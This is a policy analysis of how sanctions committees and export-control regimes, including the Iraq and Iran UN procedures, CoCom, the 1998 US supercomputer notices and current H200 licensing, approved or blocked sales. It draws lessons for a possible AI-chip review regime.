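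The same resolution shows how much work a technical list requires. Only seven months after the Council adopted the original list, the resolution raised the horsepower threshold for trucks from 300 to 370 but tightened the rule for low-bed trailers. It also added satellite-navigation jammers, powerful broadcast transmitters, circuits for certain radios that use ultra-wideband codes, and weather-modelling software.

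Russia and Syria abstained. Russia complained that the list covered plainly civilian goods and that the committee was hurting aid distribution by blocking trucks. Syria's representative said there had not been enough time to examine such a technical document. In May he had voted for the reform but regretted that it did not do more to stop members from blocking contracts for political reasons. The political argument had moved from the contracts to the list, which was still an improvement because members had to agree every few months instead of on each of several thousand sales. But a state with few technical experts was at a disadvantage in drafting the rules, as it had been in reviewing contracts.

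Neither the list nor the deadlines could affect goods that bypassed the programme. The GAO reported that Iraq was using illegal revenue to buy prohibited items and bring them in through many entry points, and that the May 2002 resolution did not address oil smuggling. The programme had leverage over authorised goods because exporters received payment from the escrow account only after UN agents had verified that the goods had arrived. The agents confirmed 3,810 consignments at five entry points in 2002, but these checks did not establish what happened to the goods later. Chip buyers normally pay the seller directly, so a chip regime would have no escrow account unless its members created one.

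An independent inquiry later concluded that the programme had met many vital goals and had probably reduced deaths from malnutrition. The inquiry also blamed members of the Security Council and the 661 Committee for giving the programme "uneven and wavering direction", according to findings reproduced by ReliefWeb. The UN office began registering applications under the reformed procedure on 1 July 2002, less than nine months before the American-led invasion of Iraq, so there was little time to see how well it worked.

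### Iran's procurement channel

Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran might still need dual-use nuclear goods for permitted activities or ordinary industry, so Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, provided a procurement channel for them.

*Information on the Procurement Channel*, a guide from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes the approval process. A state that wanted to permit a sale submitted a proposal to the Security Council. The Council forwarded it to the Procurement Working Group of the Joint Commission, where the parties to the deal met. China, France, Germany, Iran, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sat on the group, and the EU's foreign policy chief or a representative coordinated it. The group reviewed the proposal within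 a fixed period and sent a recommendation to the Council, which made the final decision and informed the proposing state.

The Iran working group could recommend only approval or disapproval, according to a paper from the EEAS (2016). If its members decided that a proposal fell outside the channel's scope, the coordinator could return it to the Council without action. The group also had to report to the Council every six months, listing the proposals. The Iraq committee's members had disagreed for years about ordinary goods before they wrote a list, so it made sense to give the Iran group a separate way to handle sales that didn't need its approval.

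Iran had an unusual seat on the working group. Unlike the Central African Republic, it could explain how it planned to use a product and hear other states' objections directly. Technical experts had a smaller role than in the reformed Iraq procedure, where they made the first decision. The IAEA attended the working group only as an observer. It went to one of seven meetings in each of two six-month periods for which reports give a figure.

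The first of those reports (United Nations, 2017) covers the first half of 2017, and the second (United Nations, 2018) covers the six months to June 2018. A UN Security Council presentation (2017) gives a running total since the channel started in January 2016.

| Period | Proposals | Approved or recommended for approval | Withdrawn | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to July 2017 | 18 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
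| First half of 2017 (included above) | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Half-year to June 2018 | 13 | 8 | 2 | 3 |

The counts show no refusals. Some of the withdrawals may have been refusals in practice, since a state that hears of an objection can withdraw its proposal to avoid a formal rejection. The channel also handled very few cases. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* counts six proposals in the first year. Two of the ten that followed in early 2017 were for goods going to Iran temporarily for an exhibition. Diplomats could read each file closely when they received about one proposal a month, so the channel's record gives little evidence of whether such a group could handle hundreds of chip shipments.

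### After the United States left the deal

The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018. It gave up its seat in the Joint Commission but remained a permanent member of the Security Council, so it still took part in the Council's final decision on each proposal. It also restored its own sanctions on Iran, so a foreign company could obtain UN approval for a sale and still face American penalties for making it.

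The United Nations (2022) reported that no state had submitted a new proposal and had it approved since 24 June of that year, though the wording leaves open whether some proposals failed. By contrast, there were eight recommendations in the half-year to June 2018. The Council did receive eight notifications of nuclear-related activities for which the deal required notice.

The American withdrawal was probably an important reason. Iran began to exceed the deal's nuclear limits in 2019, which gave suppliers and governments another reason to stay away. States kept submitting notifications of activities after the joint approval process had fallen out of use, which is the more interesting result for the design of a chip regime.

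### Sanctions that returned by default

Resolution 2231 also included a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring the earlier UN sanctions. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of another's "significant non-performance". The sanctions would then return automatically after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted.

This reversed the usual effect of a veto, which is to keep the Council from imposing sanctions. Under snapback, sanctions returned unless the Council voted to continue relief, so a veto could only help restore them. To protect Iran, Russia and China needed nine votes for continued relief and no veto from France, the United Kingdom or the United States.

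France, Germany and the United Kingdom began the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to continue sanctions relief failed, with four votes in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations. A week later Russia and China asked for a six-month delay and lost by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions were due to return at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September, which was midnight GMT, according to Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025). Some accounts therefore date their return to 28 September.

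Russia and China deny that the sanctions returned. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* reports that in March 2026 Russia's representative said the United States had left the deal in 2018 and the three European states had also repeatedly violated it, so all four had lost the right to invoke snapback. On this view, the remaining measures expired in October 2025, when resolution 2231 was due to end. The United States, France and Britain replied that the snapback process had been completed and that every UN member now had to apply the sanctions.

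The European position seems stronger on the wording, because any participant could start the process of restoring sanctions and the three European states had not left the deal. The opposing argument depends on a broader principle, that a state which breaks an agreement should not benefit from its enforcement clause. That principle has some force, but resolution 2231 did not give anyone the authority to decide whether a participant had forfeited its rights. The UN Secretariat has acted as if the sanctions are in force. The United Nations noted in June 2026 that the Secretariat had restored the website and sanctions list of the 1737 Committee, which had supervised the original sanctions, but this left open what Russia and China would do.

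### A committee that cannot meet

The 1737 Committee formally exists but does not function. It had not met in the year after its restoration, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. In September 2026, Russia and China blocked its work for a fourth consecutive quarter. Massoud (2026) reports in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* that it still had no chair.

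The snapback also restored a panel of experts to monitor violations, but the committee never appointed anyone to it. Members had to agree on the experts by consensus (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, as Russia had vetoed the panel for North Korea two years earlier.

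The two countries could not stop the Council from discussing Iran, however. They voted against the agenda in March and again on 27 October, when the head of the IAEA reported that Iran was still withholding access needed to verify its declared nuclear material. Both meetings went ahead, the second after a vote that News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) records. The balance of opinion hardly changed from one vote to the next, but the decision rule did:

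| Decision in 2026 | For–against–abstaining | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a Council meeting on Iran (March and October) | 11–2–2 | Nine votes, without a veto | Meetings took place |
| Extend the expert panel's mandate (September) | 11–2–2 | Nine votes, with a veto | Mandate ended |
| Appoint the experts | No vote | Consensus | No panel |

This paralysis mainly restricts the states that accept the sanctions, because they have no working committee to grant an exemption for a sale to Iran. If the 1737 Committee follows the same practice as the Haiti committee, it also has no chair to circulate their requests. China and Russia consider the sanctions void, so they see no need to request exemptions.

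If the default is approval, a deadlock would let goods through instead of blocking them. In the reformed Iraq procedure, goods went ahead if the committee took no action in ten working days. If two members had been able to prevent that committee from meeting, every listed item would have gone through. A non-objection regime for AI chips would need to distinguish a committee that has reviewed a sale and stayed silent from one that cannot act. Its members would also need to agree in advance on who decides whether the regime is still in force, and on whether a state that has left it or broken its rules can still object.

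To get around the deadlock, the United States was promoting a new multilateral body in October 2026 to monitor the Iran sanctions (Massoud 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). Iran rejects even the UN's reporting on resolution 2231. In a letter dated 2 December, its representative argued that the resolution had expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Secretary-General no longer had a mandate to report on it (Tehran Times 2026, *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*).

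## How did governments approve computer exports before AI chips?

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies reviewed individual computer sales through a committee in which every member had a veto. In 1998 the United States introduced a notification and non-objection procedure for computers. This is the closest precedent for such a regime for AI chips, although only US agencies could object. Both systems set limits on computing speed, and governments had to keep raising those limits as ordinary machines got faster.

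### The Cold War committee

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, tried to keep strategic goods out of the Soviet Union and other communist countries. It began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members and eventually had 17, the United States and 16 allies, including Japan and most of NATO. It was not based on a treaty and could not enforce its decisions. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the founders probably never put their agreement in writing. Members also kept the committee's work secret, and without that secrecy some might have come under pressure at home to leave.

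American aid held the committee together at first. In 1949 Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in US aid, more than three times the value of its trade with Eastern Europe. Under the Battle Act, the US threatened to end aid to countries that sold restricted goods to the communist bloc, but it never did. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, so the threat had lost much of its force, though the allies stayed in the committee. In the late 1970s West German officials wanted it to be less cumbersome but still considered it necessary, and most French officials thought it worked rather well for an unofficial body.

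CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, nuclear goods and industrial goods. Most of the arguments were about the industrial list, which included computers. By one estimate, the embargo grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and shrank to 118 by July 1958.

By the mid-1980s members were using five procedures, depending on how sensitive the goods were. The National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* describes them:

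| Procedure | What the exporting government did | Role of the other members |
|---|---|---|
| General exception | Asked for an exception to the embargo | All had to approve |
| Favourable consideration | Submitted the sale for review | Inclined to approve if the sale met set conditions |
| 45-day review | Asked the committee to clear a make and model | Decided once for the whole product |
| Notification | Told the committee 30 days before shipment | Could not withhold approval |
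| National discretion | Reported sales every month, usually afterwards | None before the sale |

The notification procedure matches the notice-only rule in the hypothetical shipment of 10,000 chips. The 45-day review saved work because once members had cleared a computer model, later sales of it faced lighter controls or none.

### How often members refused

Representatives met every week in Paris to consider requests for exceptions and were supposed to decide within 18 days. If they didn't, the request automatically came back two weeks later, and the requesting government could then ask for further weekly extensions. A member's silence could delay a sale but never counted as approval.

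The Office of Technology Assessment gives the results for four years:

| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 (90%) | 12 | 16 | 109 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 (92%) | 22 | 36 | 94 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 (84%) | 36 | 36 | 101 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 (77%) | 31 | 44 | 176 |

CoCom never refused more than 3.4% of a year's requests, whereas the Iraq committee blocked 47% of the applications under its no-objection procedure in 2002. The United States objected in 30 of the 31 CoCom cases that failed in 1977. It was also a major applicant, and CoCom refused none of its 419 requests. CoCom had 15 members in 1977, and if they had objected independently and equally often, each would have had to oppose only about one request in 500 to produce that year's refusals.

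Counting only refusals leaves out the sales that governments gave up on. The 36 requests that members withdrew in 1976 were worth $187 million, more than the $162 million in sales the committee approved. One or two very large deals could account for this. Governments also kept some difficult cases away from the committee. When Britain first proposed selling Harrier jets to China, for example, it dealt with the other governments directly.

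A CoCom member whose proposed export was vetoed in committee could still approve it by declaring a "national interest exception". Governments did so only about 12 times in CoCom's first 30 years, so members mostly respected one another's vetoes though they had no legal obligation to.

Delay caused more resentment in CoCom than refusal, and the United States caused the most delay. It sent an ally's request to a working group of officials from five departments, advised by the CIA, and the request could go up through two more levels if they disagreed. The GAO examined 76 requests from 1977 and found that the United States reserved its opinion more often and for longer than other members. Some of the American officials responsible did not know that CoCom had deadlines.

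Some foreign officials and businessmen suspected Washington of holding up their sales to help American firms. French officials complained more broadly that a country might object to a product its own industry could not yet make, then drop the objection once it could. A National Academies panel looked for evidence that the United States used the exceptions process for unfair commercial advantage and found none, according to the Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*. The panel also explained why the suspicion persisted. Governments of small countries often lacked technical experts and asked industry advisers to help evaluate a sale. Those advisers could learn what a foreign competitor was selling, even after officials had removed the most sensitive details.

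An AI chip committee could easily have the same problem, since a member that wanted advice on an Nvidia sale might have to ask one of Nvidia's competitors. The panel reported a proposal to give CoCom a larger technical staff so that small countries would not depend on industry. It also suggested a file of past decisions for members and a public version, published perhaps six months later without commercial details. Either would have helped exporters more than the secrecy of the UN committees does.

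A committee cannot properly review a sale that the exporter has misdescribed. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian company, supplied the controllers. The companies had told their governments that the equipment was simpler than it was. The sales became a public scandal in 1987, several years after the machines had arrived.

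### Ten years of argument over computers

Computers made up more than half the value of approved exceptions in 1976 and 1977. The United States was the preferred or only supplier of many of these computers, which helps explain why it made so many requests even though it had the strictest views of any member.

But the United States did not fully control the supply of computers. In July 1978 President Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency. He reversed the policy in April 1979, but a French company eventually won the contract, so the refusal lost Sperry-Univac the sale without keeping a computer from Tass.

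After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, CoCom stopped granting exceptions to the embargo for the Soviet Union. This made the technical limits much more important, because a computer that exceeded them could no longer be sold to a Soviet buyer under an exception. Members had already been arguing about the limits for years, and the dispute lasted a decade in all, according to the National Academies. They reached a compromise in 1984, which took effect on 1 January 1985.

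The compromise used a computer's "processing data rate", in millions of bits per second. Mann (1985), in *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, reported three of the bands:

- From 5 to 15 million, each government could approve sales on its own and report them monthly.
- From 28 to 48 million, other members had 30 days to review a sale and were expected to look on it favourably if the buyer was suitable.
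- At 48 million or more, every member had to agree.

Three weeks after the agreement took effect, American officials disagreed about what an objection did in the middle band. The Defense Department said one objection would stop a sale, which would have made this close to a non-objection procedure. Dan Hoydysh, a Commerce Department official, told Mann it was unclear on what grounds a member could object and whether an objection amounted to a veto. His superior thought an objection would probably have to claim that the buyer was really military.

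Members had a numerical limit but still had to agree on what they were measuring. The compromise exempted some "embedded" computers from control, but Hoydysh warned that one reading of "embedded" would exclude everything that industry actually built. American officials worried that allies would read the text more generously and win the sales. The Commerce Department planned to check the monthly reports for signs of this and to publish its own interpretations.

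Old limits were hard to remove because members had to agree unanimously to take an item off the list, just as they did to add one. The National Academies panel accepted unanimity for additions but thought requiring it for removals was a mistake, because one government could preserve a control that the others no longer believed in and might stop enforcing. It suggested letting members remove items without unanimity. It also proposed a "sunset" rule, perhaps only for the least sensitive goods, that would drop an item from the list at the next review unless members agreed to keep it.

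CoCom relaxed its limits as relations with the Soviet Union improved. In January 1988, members meeting in Versailles agreed to stop controlling some less sophisticated computers and to police the remaining controls more closely (Lachica and Browning, 1988, *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*). In 1990 the United States proposed letting Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union buy goods up to the level already allowed for China without case-by-case permission, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990).

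The relaxation that followed let companies request licences for computers of up to 1,000 million bits per second, about 20 times the top threshold of 1985. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, which had agreed to prevent re-exports, would get favourable consideration up to 2,000 million bits per second. Tech Monitor listed both IBM's large 3090E computers and personal computers with Intel's 80486 chip among the machines covered, so by then a rule written for mainframes also applied to desktop machines.

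Supercomputers had fewer suppliers, and the United States and Japan made a separate agreement about them. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) lists both this agreement and CoCom as multilateral arrangements for powerful computers. Two governments can coordinate more easily than 17, as long as no third country makes comparable machines.

CoCom ended in 1994, when its main target no longer existed. A British government file from the transition, summarised in NonPro Archive's *Pages 42-49 from FCO 177-1303* (2023), proposed guidelines based on transparency and responsibility, with each state keeping its own export controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which followed, dropped CoCom's veto over individual sales.

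### Ten days to object

After CoCom ended, the United States relied more on its own rules. In 1996 it removed licence requirements for most computer sales to civilian buyers. Exporters selling to Tier 3, a group of 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel, had to work out for themselves whether a buyer had military connections. In 1997 it emerged that several powerful computers had gone to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China without a licence. Congress responded that November with a law requiring advance notice.

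The law measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Notices covered machines between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS going to civilian buyers in Tier 3. Anything faster already needed a licence, as did any sale in this range to a known military buyer. The lower limit equals two billion operations per second. An H100 performs roughly 500,000 times as many, although the two measures account differently for the length of the numbers being processed.

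The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, which later became the Bureau of Industry and Security, set out the procedure in *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998).

1. The exporter filled in the ordinary licence application form and marked it as a notice. The bureau estimated that this took about 53 minutes. It registered a notice only when the form was complete.
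2. Within 24 hours the bureau sent the notice to the Defense, Energy and State Departments and to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), a separate agency that later became part of the State Department.
3. The agencies had nine days to object in writing. They could not stop the clock.
4. If nobody objected, the exporter could ship on the eleventh day after registration. If one agency objected, the notice became a licence application.
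5. Within 30 days of shipping, the exporter reported the buyer's name and address and the model or serial numbers of the machines.

An American agency that was unsure about a sale could not place a hold, as a UN committee member could, so it had to either object or allow the export. This made the procedure fast, but it also meant that agencies probably objected to some sales because they wanted more information. An objection did not have to be final, because the bureau could ask the exporter for that information once the notice had become a licence application.

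Even after the government had cleared a notice by not objecting, the exporter still needed a licence if it knew that its customer designed missiles. An AI chip regime would need a similar rule. Otherwise, a seller that knew of a problem could defend the sale by saying that the reviewers had not known about it.

### What happened to 938 notices

The GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) covers every notice from 3 February 1998, when the procedure began, to 19 March 1999. Of the 938 notices, 828 passed, 101 drew an objection and nine were incomplete. The government therefore received about 209 notices a quarter, nearly half the earlier upper bound on the number of 10,000-H100 shipments. This means a single government can review sales at roughly the necessary pace, at least when it allows most of them.

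| Destination | Notices | Passed | Drew an objection | Objection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 503 | 442 | 59 | 12% |
| Israel | 95 | 82 | 10 | 11% |
| Russia | 94 | 91 | 3 | 3% |
| India | 39 | 18 | 21 | 54% |
| All others | 207 | 195 | 8 | 4% |
| Total | 938 | 828 | 101 | 11% |

India's figure mostly reflects its nuclear tests of May 1998, after which the United States imposed sanctions. Many of the objections for China concerned sales to telecommunications companies. ACDA objected to 29 such sales because its officials believed the companies had close ties with the Chinese military and could use the computers to improve the military's command and control.

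ACDA objected 59 times, the Defense Department 55 times, the State Department 14 times, the Commerce Department three times and the Energy Department never. The 131 objections covered 101 sales, so only one agency objected to at least 71 of them. But the Commerce Department told the GAO that an agency would often stay silent if another had already objected, so the counts understate how many agencies had doubts.

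Even so, the agencies' objections overlapped more than chance would predict. If each agency had objected at its actual rate but independently of the others, about 125 sales would have drawn at least one objection, but only 101 did. Agencies that work for the same government and see much of the same intelligence tend to worry about the same buyers. The silence that Commerce described was also safer than silence in the volunteer's dilemma discussed earlier, because an agency that knew another had objected could skip the work without letting the sale through.

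The agencies sometimes disagreed about which reasons for objecting to a sale were legitimate. The State Department objected to two sales to Chinese public security bodies and to one that passed through an intermediary in Serbia, citing foreign policy and human rights. In its guidance, the White House told agencies to say whether a sale risked diversion to a military or weapons-related user. State thought this allowed other reasons, but Commerce disagreed.

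Once an agency objected, the sale usually died:

| Result of the licence application | After an objection | Submitted directly by exporters |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 16 (16%) | 53 (36%) |
| Denied | 6 (6%) | 9 (6%) |
| Returned without action | 79 (78%) | 84 (58%) |
| Total | 101 | 146 |

The second column covers applications from January 1998 to March 1999 in which the exporter asked for a licence from the start. Those exporters were probably better prepared. Companies that filed notices had not expected to need a licence, and many could not provide the extra information within the 30 days allowed. The government typically wanted to know more about the buyer, any remote users, and who would install or service the computer.

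Returning an application without action did not formally refuse the sale, but the GAO notes that it had the same effect, because the exporter still needed a licence. In some of these cases, the buyer had cancelled, changed the planned use or ordered a different machine. Commerce had no system for tracking resubmitted applications, though a licensing officer said there were very few. If the returned cases count as blocked, 85 of the 101 sales failed, but the official record shows only six denials. CoCom's withdrawals and the empty refusal column for Iran's procurement channel may hide similar cases.

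All 16 approvals had the same conditions. The buyer had to follow a security plan and could not re-export or transfer the computer without Commerce's approval. The exporter had to verify delivery and installation. These conditions are a fair argument for treating an objection as the start of a closer review instead of a veto, because a sale that looked too risky for a ten-day check could still go ahead on stricter terms.

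### One check in China

The law also required post-shipment verification of every computer above 2,000 MTOPS sent to a Tier 3 country, including those exported without a licence. The GAO counted 390 such exports in the year from 18 November 1997. Officials had completed checks on 104 of them, or 27%.

China received 191 of the computers, and officials had completed one check there. China refused checks before June 1998, citing its sovereignty, so officials could not check 105 of the machines. It then agreed to checks under certain conditions, but officials could not check another 82 because exporters had shipped them without Chinese end-user certificates. The US government did not require these certificates for all such computers until February 1999. Outside China, officials completed about half of the checks.

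Inspectors recorded the serial number, asked who had remote access and looked for signs of a mismatch, such as unusually strict security for a commercial site. They could confirm where a computer was, but had more difficulty establishing what people did with it. All 104 completed checks were favourable, but one unfinished check found that a distributor had sold two computers to a military user, apparently in breach of US rules. The 104 favourable results are weak evidence about the computers that nobody had inspected, especially in China, where access was hardest to get.

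Commerce complained that the work took staff away from investigations. It warned that the checks would soon become impossible because more machines would exceed 2,000 MTOPS as computers became more powerful and cheaper. The GAO replied that Commerce had not shown when this would happen, but the trend was real.

### When ordinary chips passed the limit

Chipmakers' processors reached the law's performance threshold in under two years. Another 1999 GAO report, *Export Controls*, gives manufacturers' performance estimates for the processors on sale that October and those due in 2000. McLoughlin and Fergusson give the figure for 2004.

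| Hardware | MTOPS | Compared with the limits |
|---|---|---|
| One Intel Pentium III, October 1999 | 1,710 | Below the notice threshold of 2,000 |
| One AMD Athlon, October 1999 | 2,130 | Above it |
| One Motorola G4, October 1999 | 2,469 | Above it |
| Eight Pentium III Xeons, October 1999 | 8,983 | Above the old licence limit of 7,000 |
| Four faster Xeons, due by July 2000 | 6,250 | Just below the new notice threshold of 6,500 |
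| Eight faster Xeons, due by July 2000 | 12,251 | Just below the new licence limit of 12,300 |
| New desktop computer, 2004 | 6,000 to 12,000 | Up to six times the original notice threshold |

The government raised the licence limit for civilian buyers to 12,300 MTOPS in July 1999, and it raised the notice threshold to 6,500 MTOPS in January 2000. It chose the new limits to fit the computers manufacturers were about to sell. The computers approved for Tier 3 between November 1997 and August 1999 averaged 3,568 MTOPS, so most probably would not have needed notice under the new threshold.

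These machines still had military uses. A study for the Defense and Commerce Departments found that computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS could support the design of strike aircraft and sensors for hunting submarines. President Clinton's report to Congress argued that computers at every level had significant military uses, but that the government should stop controlling these machines because they were too widely available.

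The GAO was not convinced that the government had shown this. Neither the report nor the regulations defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". Defense officials said that manufacturers would produce millions of four- and eight-processor systems, but an industry study predicted that about 550,000 four-processor machines and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor machines would be sold in 2000. Buyers who wanted to add Pentium III processors to an eight-processor machine had to go back to the manufacturer. American companies and their partners also dominated the world market, and Germany and Japan had similar export controls.

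Further increases raised the threshold to 85,000 MTOPS. At that level, the same computers needed both a notice and a licence, so the notices served no purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses* gives 20 March 2001 as the date when exporters no longer had to file them. The legal requirement remained law, and in May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1997 provisions.

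Faster chips explain the first increase in the limit better than the last. Requiring a notice for each sale makes little sense once a single ordinary processor exceeds 2,000 MTOPS. But three years after the notices ended, a new desktop computer still reached no more than about a seventh of 85,000 MTOPS. Large servers and linked computers could have justified a limit well above the desktop level, but choosing 85,000 also meant deciding how much trade to leave unreviewed.

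### Did the notices catch risky buyers?

The GAO's main evidence that the notices worked came from nine buyers that had previously received powerful computers without a licence. When exporters gave notice of further sales to them, agencies objected, and only one of the nine eventually got its computer. The Commerce Department replied that these sales equalled only 2.6% of the earlier unlicensed exports. That is a weak criticism, because a screening procedure is supposed to pick out a small minority.

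A better criticism is that four of the nine buyers were in India, and the agencies objected to those because of the new sanctions, which would have applied without any notices. The other five, four in China and one in Israel, are stronger evidence that the notices mattered. They included Chinese telecommunications companies and universities that the agencies suspected of passing technology to military or weapons programmes. But nobody has shown that these buyers would have misused the computers, and the agencies could not use the notices to recover machines the buyers already had.

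The small burden on exporters is a stronger argument for the procedure. Nearly nine sales in ten went ahead after ten days and an hour of paperwork, and the government learned who was buying powerful computers and where the machines were going. Under the 1996 rules, it had relied on exporters to recognise suspicious customers.

Buyers could get around an objection. After some objections, exporters cancelled their applications and instead supplied computers below 2,000 MTOPS, which needed no licence. Buyers could then link several small computers into a cluster, which McLoughlin and Fergusson say dramatically lowered the cost of powerful computing. They could also assemble a fast computer from parts, because the United States let many civilian buyers import processors of up to 1,900 MTOPS directly.

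Later licensing guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security addressed part of this problem by requiring exporters to count the performance of the whole system. In its example, a buyer with a 69,000-MTOPS computer wants to add 140,000 MTOPS, and the exporter must apply for the combined 209,000. Applications also had to identify remote users, their locations and how much of the computer they could use. Both requirements would suit AI chips better than a limit on each machine, since developers train models on thousands of linked chips and often rent them from someone else.

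An AI chip regime could also avoid a fixed speed limit, for example by reviewing the largest purchases each year regardless of their absolute size. Faster hardware would not make such a rule obsolete, but reviewers would gradually stop seeing purchases large enough to have worried them a few years earlier. That matters if the danger comes from reaching a particular capability rather than from having more computing power than others. In his report, Clinton took the danger of particular capabilities seriously but still gave up on controlling it because the hardware had become too common.

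The American procedure is weaker evidence of how several states would behave. All five reviewers belonged to one government, so the president could settle their disputes. None of them had exports of its own for the others to block, so they weren't tempted to trade one approval for another. If China or the Netherlands had also been able to object, an exporter might have had to satisfy governments with different intelligence and allies, and with their own companies to protect.

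## Who must approve an AI chip shipment today?

As of early December 2026, a sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to a company in China needs an export licence from the United States and import approval from China. The two governments decide separately. Washington is worried about giving China too much computing power, and Beijing about depending on American suppliers. In November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to two people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

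### Inside the US government

The exporter applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS considers the item, its intended use, the reliability of everyone involved and any available intelligence. Under its regulations, BIS should decide without other agencies where possible, but it reviews H200 sales to China with them.

If the agencies disagree, the case moves up through a series of committees. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) gives the Advisory Committee on Export Policy 11 days to decide a disputed case. A dissenting agency then has five days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, which the Secretary of Commerce chairs. The head of the agency must appeal in writing and cite a legal basis. Without an appeal, the committee's decision is final. The current rules, in BIS's *Procedures for processing license applications*, allow 90 calendar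 days from registration to resolve an application or refer it to the President.

Under the Export Administration Act, which Congress replaced in 2018, Commerce treated an agency that missed its deadline as having no objection (US Code, 2010). In the 2018 law, Congress recommended that licensing stay consistent with Executive Order 12981 of 1995 (GovInfo). The rule on missed deadlines probably survives in some form, because BIS would struggle to meet a 90-day limit if one agency could hold up an application indefinitely by not responding.

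The exporter, however, cannot treat silence as approval. The 2018 law only urges the department to process most applications within about 30 days, according to Civic Source's *section 4815*. It also requires BIS to be open with applicants about the status of their requests and the reasons for any denial, which is more than the UN committees offered. US licensing therefore seems to combine two of the rules from the imagined shipment, with non-objection among the agencies and explicit approval for the exporter.

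Political pressure can affect a decision in ways the formal procedure doesn't show. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the November text that tightened BIS's rules.

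### Chips that can go without a licence

Two licence exceptions cover less sensitive chips. The first, Notified Advanced Computing, applies to sales to Macau, to countries under a US arms embargo (including China) and to firms headquartered in any of these places. It covers the fastest gaming cards and some data-centre chips below the main performance limit, but not the H200, which is too powerful.

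The exporter notifies BIS 25 days before shipping. BIS can then allow the sale under the licence exception or require a licence application. Similarly, in 1998, if an agency objected to an exporter's notice of a computer sale, the notice became a licence application.

The second exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, covers similar chips going to the other destinations that need a licence. It requires no advance notice, so BIS has no chance to stop an individual sale. The same gaming card can need 25 days' notice for one country and none for another. Neither exception is among the two that Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists as abolished by BIS in November.

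Both exceptions depend mainly on how powerful each chip is, so they can miss a buyer who orders many weaker chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, three of China's largest internet companies, have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, according to CNA. The cards are less powerful than the H200 and comply with the export rules, but the orders had a combined list price of over $35 billion. The Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have scaled its review to the size of an order, then withdrew it.

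### The January 2026 rule for China and Macau

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied a presumption of denial to H200 sales to China. It then moved to case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is within both limits, with the same TPP as the H100 and faster memory that moves about 4,800 gigabytes a second.

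If Nvidia wanted to sell the imagined 10,000 chips as H200s to a Chinese company, it would have to show several things:

- The sale would not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips meant for American users.
- Total exports of the product to China and Macau would stay at or below half of what American customers had received for use at home, measured in TPP.
- The buyer was not a military or weapons-related user and would screen its own customers, so that no such user could rent the chips.
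- If the buyer rented out the chips, it would not pass on models trained on them to anyone the application hadn't named, unless BIS agreed.
- An independent American laboratory would test a sample from the shipment in the United States.

An application without these assurances goes back to the presumption of denial. BIS can also stop sales indirectly by revoking the laboratory's qualification, which it can do at any time and for any reason. The laboratory's clients then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another qualified laboratory.

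The supply cap rises with Nvidia's US sales, so it sets no fixed limit on how much computing power China can buy. To export 10,000 H200s to China, Nvidia must have shipped at least 20,000 to American users since the product's launch.

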